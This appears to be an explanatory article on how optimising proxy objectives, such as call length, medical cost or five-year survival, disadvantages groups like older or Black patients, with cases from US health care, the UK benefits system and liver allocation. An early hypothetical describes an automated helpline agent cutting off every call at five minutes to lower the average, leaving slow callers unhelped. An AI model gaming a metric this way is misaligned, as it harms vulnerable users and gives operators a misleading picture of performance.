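# How optimising proxy objectives in deployed AI systems can disadvantage groups of users without intent

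## Proxy objectives and disadvantage without intent

A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that developers build an AI system to optimise in place of the goal they care about. For example, an insurer that wants to solve its callers' problems might use phone software that minimises the length of calls, and a news site that wants informed readers might use software that maximises clicks. Optimising the proxy may work well for most users but still leave one group, such as older callers, consistently worse off. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the software has no record of callers' ages.

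### How a measurable stand-in replaces the goal

Deployed systems mostly get their objective in one of two ways. In supervised learning, developers collect past cases, each with features (the facts available at the time) and a label (the recorded outcome the model must learn to predict). Training then adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels. In systems that learn by acting, such as recommenders, developers define a reward, a number that follows each action, and training adjusts the system to increase the expected total reward. In both cases, training gives no weight to anything the label or reward leaves out.

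The intended goal is seldom recorded in a database. Social scientists call such a goal a construct, meaning an abstraction, like socioeconomic status, that cannot be observed directly. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues that measuring a construct always involves assumptions, which analysts should state and test before using the measurements. In practice, organisations use the data they have. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of a school that measures "academic success" by graduations and a hospital that measures "quality of care" by readmissions.

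Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose labels. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes and first used heart disease as the label, but it was hard to predict, so they switched to kidney function, which the available biomarkers tracked closely. Another defined the "academic work ethic" of new students as the gap between their school grades and the grades that their test scores predicted. This label correlated with whether students later stayed and graduated, but it would also give a lower score to a student whose grades had suffered because of an evening job.

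Several interviewees had strict cut-offs for predictive performance but were more flexible about validity, meaning whether the label captures the intended goal. Guerdan and colleagues suggest this is because validity cannot be expressed as a single number. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common this flexibility is, but they show that competent people can arrive at a doubtful label by reasonable steps.

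### A helpline that rewards short calls

Suppose 100 people call a helpline. Eighty of them need four minutes each. The other twenty need ten minutes each because they speak slowly, hear poorly or want figures repeated. Older people are probably over-represented among these twenty. If the helpline helps everyone fully, the calls take 520 minutes in total, an average of 5.2 minutes each.

Now the operator tells an automated agent to reduce the average call length, and the agent starts cutting off every call that reaches five minutes. The eighty quick callers are unaffected. The agent cuts off the twenty slow callers before their problems are solved, and does so again when they call back. The helpline has now handled 120 calls in the same 520 minutes, so the average has fallen to 4.3 minutes. The operator's dashboard shows an improvement of a sixth, although the helpline has saved no time and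 the slow callers' problems are still unsolved.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is familiar in the industry. Contact Center Pipeline, a trade magazine, warns from practitioners' experience, not measurement, that coaching agents on speed often makes customers feel rushed and increases repeat calls. Automated menus can also cause difficulty. STAMMA (2025), a British charity for people who stammer, surveyed 356 people about phoning businesses. One respondent described repeating a 14-digit tracking number about ten times to a voice-activated menu and ending in tears. This single account doesn't show how common such difficulties are. Seifert (2026) observes in *Generative AI in aging societies* that generative AI increasingly handles people's first contact with an organisation, so the setting matters more each year.

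Call length may have been a fair sign of a well-run helpline before anybody optimised it. Goodhart's law explains why optimising a measure can make it less reliable. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the popular version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees encountered this problem with an essay-scoring tool. The team optimised the agreement statistic most prominent in the literature, and the resulting model almost never awarded the top mark, while some students rewrote an essay thirty or more times trying to get it. The link between measure and goal can also break for one group of users while it holds for everyone else. In the helpline,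 short calls still mean good service for eighty callers out of a hundred, but not for the other twenty.

### Wrong target, revealing input, deliberate exclusion

In writing on discrimination, "proxy" usually means an input that reveals membership of a group, as a postcode may reveal race, rather than an objective that stands in for another. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) surveys the definitions and finds that they centre on the capacity of one attribute, or several together, to recreate another. Tschantz leaves proxy labels out of the discussion. In the paper's running example, a parole board wants to know who will reoffend but has data only on who was convicted again within five years, and Tschantz stipulates that everyone accepts the substitute. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) notes that statisticians and some lawyers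 use "proxy" to mean a stand-in for something hard to observe, but it too uses the word for inputs that reveal group membership.

In the helpline example, rewarding short calls is a proxy objective. If the software also uses landline calls to predict call length, the landline is a proxy variable because it hints at age. Discrimination is deliberate when it is the purpose. A manager who wants fewer elderly customers discriminates deliberately, whether by telling the software to drop callers who sound over seventy or by using landlines as a discreet way to exclude them. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, a statement to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, call the second method masking. They considered unintentional discrimination more pressing because they thought it likely to be far more common and easier to overlook.

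All of these can occur in one system, and fixing one of them may not fix the others. Barocas and Selbst describe Evolv, a company whose software predicted which employees would leave. Distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors, but Evolv dropped it, aware that where people live can correlate strongly with race. Removing that input did not change the objective, low staff turnover, or settle whether turnover is a good proxy for an employee's worth.

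### Why deleting age does not repair the target

A common first response to unequal treatment by age is to remove age from the inputs. The helpline has no age input to remove, because its five-minute cut-off depends only on elapsed time and applies to everyone alike.

Deleting an input from a model may not remove the information it carried, because other features can act as proxy variables and jointly recreate it. Even if deletion worked perfectly, the model would still be predicting the wrong thing. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) makes a related point about another popular remedy, collecting more data. In its example, an engineer finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and fixes the problem by adding pictures of women. A colleague tries the same remedy on a hiring model that underrates women,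 but it doesn't help because the model learns from human ratings of candidates, and more ratings from the same source have the same bias.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, tested this on seven datasets. They changed a chosen share of one group's positive labels to negative, then trained models without giving them the protected attribute. They then measured, on uncorrupted test data, how far the groups differed in true positive rate, the share of genuine positives that a model classifies as positive.

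- For chest X-rays, where women were the group with corrupted labels, the gap rose from 0.01 to 0.09 when a fifth of the labels were wrong, and to 0.48 when all of them were.
- For German credit records, where the group was people aged 25 and under, it rose from 0.07 to 0.25 with every label wrong. With a fifth wrong it was 0.10, which is within the noise.

Leaving the disadvantaged group out of training altogether, by contrast, made little difference in most of the datasets.

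So models trained without sex or age still passed on errors tied to those attributes. Ceccon and colleagues also found that the damage was greatest where the remaining features predicted the attribute well. When they removed the features most correlated with it, the gap grew more slowly as label errors increased. Deleting an attribute can therefore help if its strong correlates are deleted too. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) cites earlier work in which removing selected features improved predictions of the true, unobserved outcome. These methods limit the effect of a bad label, but they don't make call length a measure of whether the caller got help.

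### Disparate impact

Neutral-looking requirements with unequal effects were a legal issue long before machine learning. Disparate impact is the disadvantage that a neutral rule or system causes to a protected group, whatever the intent behind it. European law calls this indirect discrimination. The doctrine goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs, and both requirements excluded Black applicants at a substantially higher rate than white ones.

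Parts of the Supreme Court's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), abridged by Teaching American History, read like a critique of a badly chosen label. A vice president testified that the company had expected its requirements to improve the general quality of its workforce. Nobody had meaningfully studied whether they related to ability on the job, and employees without diplomas were performing satisfactorily. The lower court had found no intention to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that good intent "does not redeem" procedures that work as "built-in headwinds" for minorities and do not measure job capability. The employer must show that a requirement has a manifest relationship to the work.

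In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2014; published in the *California Law Review* in 2016), Barocas and Selbst applied disparate impact doctrine to machine learning. They traced how discrimination can emerge from the ordinary steps of building a model, beginning with the choice of what to predict. An employer who wants "good" employees must define "good" as something measurable, and some definitions may disadvantage a protected group more than others.

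They were not optimistic about the legal remedy. An employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact as a business necessity if it predicts performance at work, and machine learning is designed to find predictive patterns. Unless there is a practical way to show that the patterns are spurious, they wrote, US employment law "would appear to bless" their use. Bad labels add a further difficulty, according to their testimony, because a developer who checks a model against the same biased records used to train it will see good performance. A claimant may instead propose a less discriminatory alternative, but an employer who bought the software ready-made may not have the access needed to change it.

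### Three fairness metrics

The decision in Griggs depended on a comparison of rates between groups. Computer scientists have since formalised several such comparisons as fairness metrics. In the formulas below, Ŷ is the system's decision (1 for selected), Y is the label (1 if the outcome occurred), S is the score used to make the decision, A is the person's group, and the vertical bar means "given".

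Selection-rate parity:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

The system selects the same share of each group.

Equal error rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

False alarms are equally common in each group, and so are misses.

Calibration, for every score s:

E[Y | S = s, A = a] = E[Y | S = s, A = b]

People with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to.

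When the groups differ in how often Y = 1, no system can satisfy all three except in trivial cases. A more basic problem with proxy objectives is that Y is the label, not the intended goal. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls criteria that involve the label "either meaningless or downright misleading" when the label is itself the source of the discrimination. A model that predicts which calls will finish within five minutes could be perfectly calibrated for old and young callers, with equal error rates, and the helpline could still use it to turn old callers away. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) therefore proposes a separate validity check alongside fairness metrics. Selection-rate parity does not depend on Y, but for the same reason it does not measure whether the system selected the right people.

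### Age as a group attribute

The formulas require two groups, a and b, but age is continuous, so someone has to choose a cutoff. The German credit data above divide people at 25, while a pension provider might divide them at 65. A system that fails people over 85 can look adequate in a report on "65 and over", because the younger pensioners outnumber them.

People also age, so if a rule that favours older people stays in force, today's young people will benefit from it later, and unequal treatment in any one year may even out over a lifetime. This doesn't help someone who faces the decision only once or who dies before benefiting. Differences between age groups can also come from when people were born rather than how old they are. People now in their eighties first used computers late in life, unlike those who will reach eighty in 2060.

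The law is more permissive about age than about race. The US Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects only workers aged 40 or over. Courts have allowed disparate impact claims under it, according to the legal news site LexBlog, but an employer can defend the practice as based on a reasonable factor other than age. In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 lets an organisation justify even direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. An unequal effect on an age group is therefore a reason to ask for a justification, and there may be a good one. *AI ageism* (Stypinska, 2022) finds that research on fairness in AI has concentrated on gender and race and paid too little attention to age.

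A proxy objective can come to disadvantage an age group, or any other, by several mechanisms:

- The label measures different things in different groups, as when a health system uses the cost of past care to represent patients' need for care.
- The objective counts benefit only up to a fixed horizon, such as five years of survival, and so ignores most of what a younger patient stands to gain.
- The objective averages over all users, so that poor service to a small group barely affects the total. If the badly served then leave, the system has still less data from them to learn from, which is a feedback loop.
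- Clicks, speed or the price of showing an advertisement stand in for benefit to the user, and the groups differ in how readily they click, how fast they go or how much they cost to reach.

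## Labels that measure different things in different groups

Two patients can be equally ill and have very different medical bills because one of them sees doctors less often. If a hospital trains a model on bills to find its sickest patients, the model will rate the patient with the smaller bills as healthier. When this happens more in one group than in another, the label is biased, and predicting bills more accurately does not help.

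### A perfect predictor of the wrong quantity

Write the label as the intended goal plus an error:

Y = Y* + e

Y is the label, such as the cost of the care a patient received. Y* is the intended goal, here the cost of the care the patient needed, and e is the difference between them. Hospital records contain Y but not Y*, so nobody can look up e for a real patient.

Some errors do little harm to a ranking. If a billing system records every cost $500 too low, the patients stay in the same order. If the errors are random and follow the same pattern in every group, they blur the order without favouring anyone. Label bias arises when the average error differs between groups:

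E[e | A = a] ≠ E[e | A = b]

Now suppose the developers do as well as anyone could, and build a model whose score S equals Y for every person. The gap between the groups' average scores is then:

E[S | A = a] − E[S | A = b] = (E[Y* | A = a] − E[Y* | A = b]) + (E[e | A = a] − E[e | A = b])

The first bracket is the real difference in need, and the second is the difference in error. If the groups have equal needs, the model still scores one group higher by the full difference in error. If group b has somewhat greater needs, a large enough difference in error still makes the model rank group a higher.

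A hypothetical example shows how this affects a decision. A hospital has two equally ill groups of 100 patients each. Group A gets all the care it needs, but Group B gets 60% of it, perhaps because its members are over 80 and struggle to reach the clinic.

| Patients in each group | Care each one needs | Cost of each in group a | Cost of each in group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $30,000 | $30,000 | $18,000 |
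| 20 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| 70 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |

The average error is zero in group a and −$4,200 in group b, which is 40% of the average need of $10,500. The hospital has 20 places on a programme for its sickest patients and fills them using a model that predicts cost perfectly. The model ranks group a's ten sickest patients first, at $30,000 each, then group a's next twenty, at $20,000 each, and then group b's ten sickest, at $18,000 each. All twenty places go to group a, whereas a ranking by need would give each group ten. An audit that compared scores with costs would find nothing wrong, because the two match for every patient.

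### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

A commercial algorithm widely used in American health care worked much like this example. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had its inputs, scores and label, along with the patients' later health records. Outside researchers rarely get this much data on a live system. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

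The algorithm helped a large academic hospital choose patients for high-risk care management, a programme that gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. It used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending for the year. The hospital's system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted spending for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who decided whether the programme would help.

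Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They first compared the algorithm's scores with patients' costs, the label it was trained to predict, and found it close to calibrated. At the median score, Black patients went on to incur costs of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

They then compared the same scores with health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score.

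The cause was a difference in spending on patients with similar health needs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients. With the specific illnesses held constant, the difference was $1,144. Black patients also had less spending on specialists and inpatient surgery, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues cite earlier research on other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and on mistrust and bias in dealings between patients and doctors.

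To measure the effect, they simulated a selection without the health gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, the Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, information that isn't available when a model selects patients, so the 46.5% figure measures the gap but doesn't predict what a better label would achieve.

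Black patients made up about 12% of the sample, so even the original 17.7% was more than their share. Someone who checked only selection rates could have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

### Three labels compared

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models on the hospital's data. The models had the same kind of inputs, again without race, and differed only in the label they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores, in data kept out of training.

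| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of these patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was reasonably good at finding patients who scored high on the other two outcomes, so a developer who looked only at predictive performance could have defended any of them. But the share of selected patients who were Black nearly doubled between the first row and the last.

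Doctors had some say in who joined the programme, but they corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Random enrolment at the same rate within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2%. This result matters for other systems because operators often present human review as the main safeguard.

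After their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the inputs and training process but changed the label to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This test used existing data, and the paper describes a wider rollout as a goal, so it does not show how many patients later got help they would otherwise have missed.

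### When cost is the real goal

An insurer might reply, with some justification, that cost is what it wants to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the choice was reasonable, since care management exists partly to save money and the patients with the highest future costs might benefit most. Predicting cost was also normal practice in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

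If an insurer only wants to predict next year's spending so that it can set aside enough money to pay claims, then Y* = Y in the notation above, so e is zero and there is no label bias. The bias appears when someone uses the same score to decide who needs a nurse, because the goal is then to predict need for care rather than spending.

An insurer that runs the programme only to save money still has reason to doubt total cost as a label. Care management increases spending on primary care and home health assistance, and saves money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital. The patients selected by a model trained on these avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of them, against 18.7% for the model trained on total cost. The avoidable-cost label was also less biased, raising the Black share of the selected group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

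The patients selected by the model trained on chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of total costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by the cost model, so an insurer that cares only about total spending would do worse by switching to the chronic-conditions model. The choice between the models depends on what the programme is for. Data cannot settle that question, although an employer or insurer may have to defend its answer legally.

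### Five sources of error in a label

Later researchers have extended the analysis from one hospital algorithm to labels in general. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, use "target variable bias" as an umbrella term for the ways a label can depart from the outcome that decision-makers care about. They identify five sources:

- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the intended goal and the recorded label. Health costs are one case. Others are re-arrest as a stand-in for reoffending and managers' reviews as a stand-in for job performance.
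- Intervention effects occur when past decisions changed the outcome. If a school tutored its weakest pupils and they passed, a model that ignores the tutoring will learn that such pupils are at low risk.
- Selective labels are outcomes that exist only for some people. A court can observe whether a defendant is re-arrested before trial only if it released the defendant.
- Selection bias arises when the facts that shaped past decisions also determined who is in the data. If judges seldom granted bail to one group, a model has few outcomes from that group and predicts worse for it.
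- Confounding occurs when something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. A doctor may have treated a patient because of a test result that the model never sees.

Measurement error can affect any prediction. The other four arise only where the decision influences the outcome, as it does in most systems in this field, since organisations make predictions to act on them. Several of the five can occur at once. In the hospital case, enrolling a patient may both improve their health and increase their costs, so later bills partly reflect the programme's effects. Obermeyer and colleagues ran separate checks to rule out a large effect of this kind on their health measures.

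Since testing a model against its own label cannot expose a bad label, Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment from earlier work on child welfare. The developer imagines a model that predicts the label with perfect accuracy and asks what could still go wrong. Any remaining worry is probably about the label. The example of the two equally ill groups is an Oracle Test with numbers. The test is free, but it relies on someone knowing, for instance, that older patients miss appointments.

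### Adding people with wrong labels

If a model serves older people badly, training it on data from more older people can make the problem worse when their labels are biased. Ceccon and colleagues tested this in the seven-dataset experiments described earlier, in which they deliberately corrupted labels. With a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels wrong, they compared a model whose training data included the whole group with one whose training data included none of it, again using the gap in true positive rates.

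Leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons. The largest change was in an income dataset, where leaving out people who were unmarried or divorced narrowed the gap by 0.13. In the German credit records, leaving out the younger borrowers narrowed it by 0.09. In the chest X-ray data, leaving out women widened the gap slightly.

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. The credit figure of 0.09 has a standard deviation of 0.17, and only the marital-status result is clearly larger than this variation. In that dataset, leaving the group out also narrowed the gap by 0.07 when the labels were correct, so biased labels account for only part of the effect. The experiments show that adding a group with biased labels can harm that group, but not that it usually does.

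A plausible explanation is that a model trained on too many negative labels for a group can learn that the group's typical features predict a negative outcome. A model trained without data from the group instead applies what it learned from everyone else, which may work tolerably well. This would also explain why, as noted earlier, label bias did the most damage where the remaining features identified the group well. A hospital should therefore check whether bills understate the needs of patients over 80 before adding thousands of them to its training data.

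### Benefit fraud and honest mistakes

In Britain, new claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first regular payment. The Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to flag requests that look fraudulent. Fraud requires intent, which no database records. According to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, the department labelled claims by whether they contained an inaccuracy, which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. If one age group finds the forms harder and makes more mistakes, this label overstates how much fraud that group commits.

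Official descriptions are vaguer. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a transparency record from December 2025, says only that the target variable is based on "historic Advances outcome data" and withholds details of the datasets. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which reports on the government's spending watchdog, says that the model was trained on past claimant data and fraud referrals and can flag claims that might contain "fraud and error". Outsiders therefore cannot check exactly how the label treats an innocent mistake.

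The evidence on unequal results is better. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Public Law Project had obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The department saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment". In July 2025 it published fuller figures in a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares each age group with people aged 35 to 44. A referral counts as correct if staff then refused the payment.

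| Age group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| 35–44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| 66 and over | 49.24 | 0.23 |

The last row is striking but not very informative, because people over 65 can receive Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1% of the data. The row above it is more informative. The model referred applicants aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as the comparison group, and those referrals were much less likely to be correct. Multiplying the two figures gives about 1.6, so the model led to more refusals per request in this age group. But it also referred people with sound requests at more than 2.8 times the comparison rate.

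The results for disability were different. The department lacked enough data on disability as the law defines it, so it looked instead at applicants who reported an illness. The model referred them 0.37 times as often as other applicants, although their referrals were 0.55 times as likely to be correct.

The department's model is less reliable for older applicants even when judged by refusal of payment, the department's own measure of success, so label bias alone does not explain the age figures. The hospital algorithm, by contrast, predicted its label accurately but was wrong about health. Any label bias in the department's model would add to the existing disparity. If refusals of older people include more honest mistakes, the true share of fraud among their referrals is even lower. The size of this effect is unknown because the published figures do not separate fraud from mistakes.

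The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running, but said it would retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. It stressed that a person makes every decision without seeing the risk score, and that referred requests that staff then approve are delayed by a median of one day. It also sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests, which partly addresses the selective-labels problem by showing what happens to requests the model would have let through. Retraining may make the model more accurate for older people, but the label will still include honest mistakes unless someone changes it.

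The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) accepts the department's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, and finds its safeguards effective. The inquiry did not concern age. Its conclusion also rests partly on classified information, and the department's figures show that the model had referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals even with nationality left out. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, which selects existing claims for review.

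### Predicted length of stay after hospital

The other case about age is still in court. In the United States, many people over 65 have Medicare Advantage, a private version of public Medicare insurance. Some need weeks in a rehabilitation or nursing facility after a hospital stay, and the insurer decides how long to pay. UnitedHealth, a large insurer, has used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days a patient will need.

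Past lengths of stay are a doubtful label for need, because when a patient left can depend on what the insurer would pay for and whether anyone was at home to help. Even an accurate prediction of the average stay is too short for patients who recover more slowly than average, and these may well be the oldest patients and those who live alone. This does a great deal of harm if staff treat the prediction as a limit, but little if they treat it as a rough guide.

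The parties dispute which of these UnitedHealth did. The plaintiffs in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions and led the company to deny care wrongfully. The health news site STAT, citing internal documents, reported that managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* repeats this claim. UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum calls the tool "a guide" to the help a patient may need, and says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

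So far the court has ruled on procedure and on which claims can go ahead. In February 2025 it dismissed several claims but let two continue, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. Neither requires the plaintiffs to prove age discrimination. By September, the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a joint filing, named eight plaintiffs suing on behalf of everyone in a similar position. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents that could show how it used the predictions, as Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reported. Georgetown Law's litigation tracker entry *declaratory and injunctive relief enjoining claim handling practices* also lists a parallel suit in Kentucky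 against Humana, another insurer, which was still at the written-argument stage in May 2025.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, gave the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. The parties then disputed whether UnitedHealth could add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), filed on August 17, the plaintiffs asked the court to refuse because the deadline for such changes had passed more than a year earlier. As of that date, the court had not decided whether nH Predict caused anyone to lose care they were entitled to.

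## The UK liver allocation score and younger patients

An accurate prediction can still disadvantage a group if it covers too short a period. Since March 2018, the UK has ranked most adults waiting for a liver by how many days of life a transplant would add over the next five years. A 30-year-old may live for decades with a new liver, but the ranking excludes most of that time.

### How the score works

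Until 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, offered each liver first to the local transplant centre. Doctors there usually gave it to their sickest suitable patient, as measured by UKELD (UK end-stage liver disease), a severity score based on a few blood results. Patients normally need a UKELD of at least 49 to join the waiting list. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced the local lists with a national one. For each donated liver, a computer now calculates a Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) for every suitable patient, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer.

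NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for hospital staff, defines the score as the area between two survival curves over five years:

TBS = ∫ [S₁(t) − S₀(t)] dt, from t = 0 to t = 1,826 days

S₁(t) is the patient's predicted chance of being alive t days from now if they receive this liver, and S₀(t) is the chance if they never receive one. The area under a survival curve is the average number of days lived, so the score is the average number of days gained within five years.

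The British Liver Trust, a charity, explains the score to patients more simply, as a comparison of their chances of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. On that description, someone who would die next week without a transplant would score the same as someone who would die in four years, but the actual score ranks the first person far higher.

The predictions come from Cox regression, a standard method for analysing survival times. It starts with a baseline curve B(t) for a reference patient and adjusts it for each patient's characteristics x, using weights β fitted to past cases:

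S(t | x) = B(t)^exp(βx)

If a patient's characteristics double the risk of death, exp(βx) is 2, so when 80% of reference patients are still alive, the model predicts that 0.8², or 64%, of patients like this one will be. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's technical paper *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), the original models used data from 4,827 waiting-list registrations and 3,484 transplants from 2006 to 2012, with separate models for patients with and without liver cancer. At launch the score used 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The current rules, in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), list 16 facts about the patient, including age, and six about the donor.

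The score allocates only some donated livers. Patients whose livers have suddenly failed come first, as do some children and people who need several organs. The score also applies only to livers from donors who were declared brain-dead. When death is declared because the donor's heart has stopped, the liver goes to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient.

### Why the count stops at five years

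The limit was set at five years because data for that length of follow-up were readily available and data for longer follow-up were not, according to an explanation quoted by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

The statisticians extracted the transplant data in July 2014, so only people transplanted before July 2009 could have even five full years of follow-up. Data on survival without a transplant were scarcer. Of 1,029 people who joined the list in 2014–15, 74% had received a transplant within two years and only 5% were still waiting. Nobody can observe how long the 74% would have lived without the operation.

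This is the selective-labels problem described earlier, and it can bias the result. Doctors had tended to transplant the sickest patients first. If the statisticians had stopped following these patients at the date of transplant, waiting would have looked safer than it was. For the original models, they compensated by giving more weight to similar patients who stayed on the list, which left wide margins of error.

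A patient charity raised the problem with the five-year limit three years before the launch. In *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*, Walmsley (2015) responded to the plans on behalf of PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC). PSC is a bile duct disease that only a transplant can cure, and doctors typically diagnose it in people in their twenties or thirties. Walmsley supported ranking by benefit in principle, but warned that a five-year cap would understate what younger patients gain. Walmsley also cited the planners' own modelling, which predicted that fewer young people, cancer patients and PSC patients would receive a liver in their first year on the list.

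The disadvantage was unintended but foreseen. Walmsley asked NHS Blood and Transplant to assess the effect on younger patients and to schedule at least three checkpoints for changes in the first five years. The Liver Advisory Group, the expert committee that oversees liver allocation, approved the scheme in principle that May.

### Equal illness, unequal scores

A 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* measured the effect of age. It combined synthetic data with records of patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of these patients, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list. The table gives the median for each age group.

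| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of illness (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients scored nearly twice as high although the two groups were equally ill. Two other severity scores, used in the United States and in the European countries that share organs through Eurotransplant, also showed no difference in illness between the groups. On the UK score, three-quarters of the younger patients scored below about 1,095, and three-quarters of the older ones scored above 1,116.

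Subtracting predicted survival without a transplant from predicted survival with one gives a gain of 1,599 − 263 = 1,336 days for the older group and 1,573 − 861 = 712 days for the younger group. (These differ slightly from the median scores because a difference between medians is not the median of the differences.) Of the 624-day gap between the groups, 598 days come from predicted survival without a transplant and only 26 from predicted survival with one.

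Survival with a transplant hardly differs between the two groups because the score caps it at 1,826 days, or five years, and both groups are already at 86% to 88% of that. A transplant that would give someone ten more years therefore counts for about as much as one that would give forty. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, meaning how soon a patient would die without a transplant, although its designers had said its main advantage was that it also considered survival after transplant.

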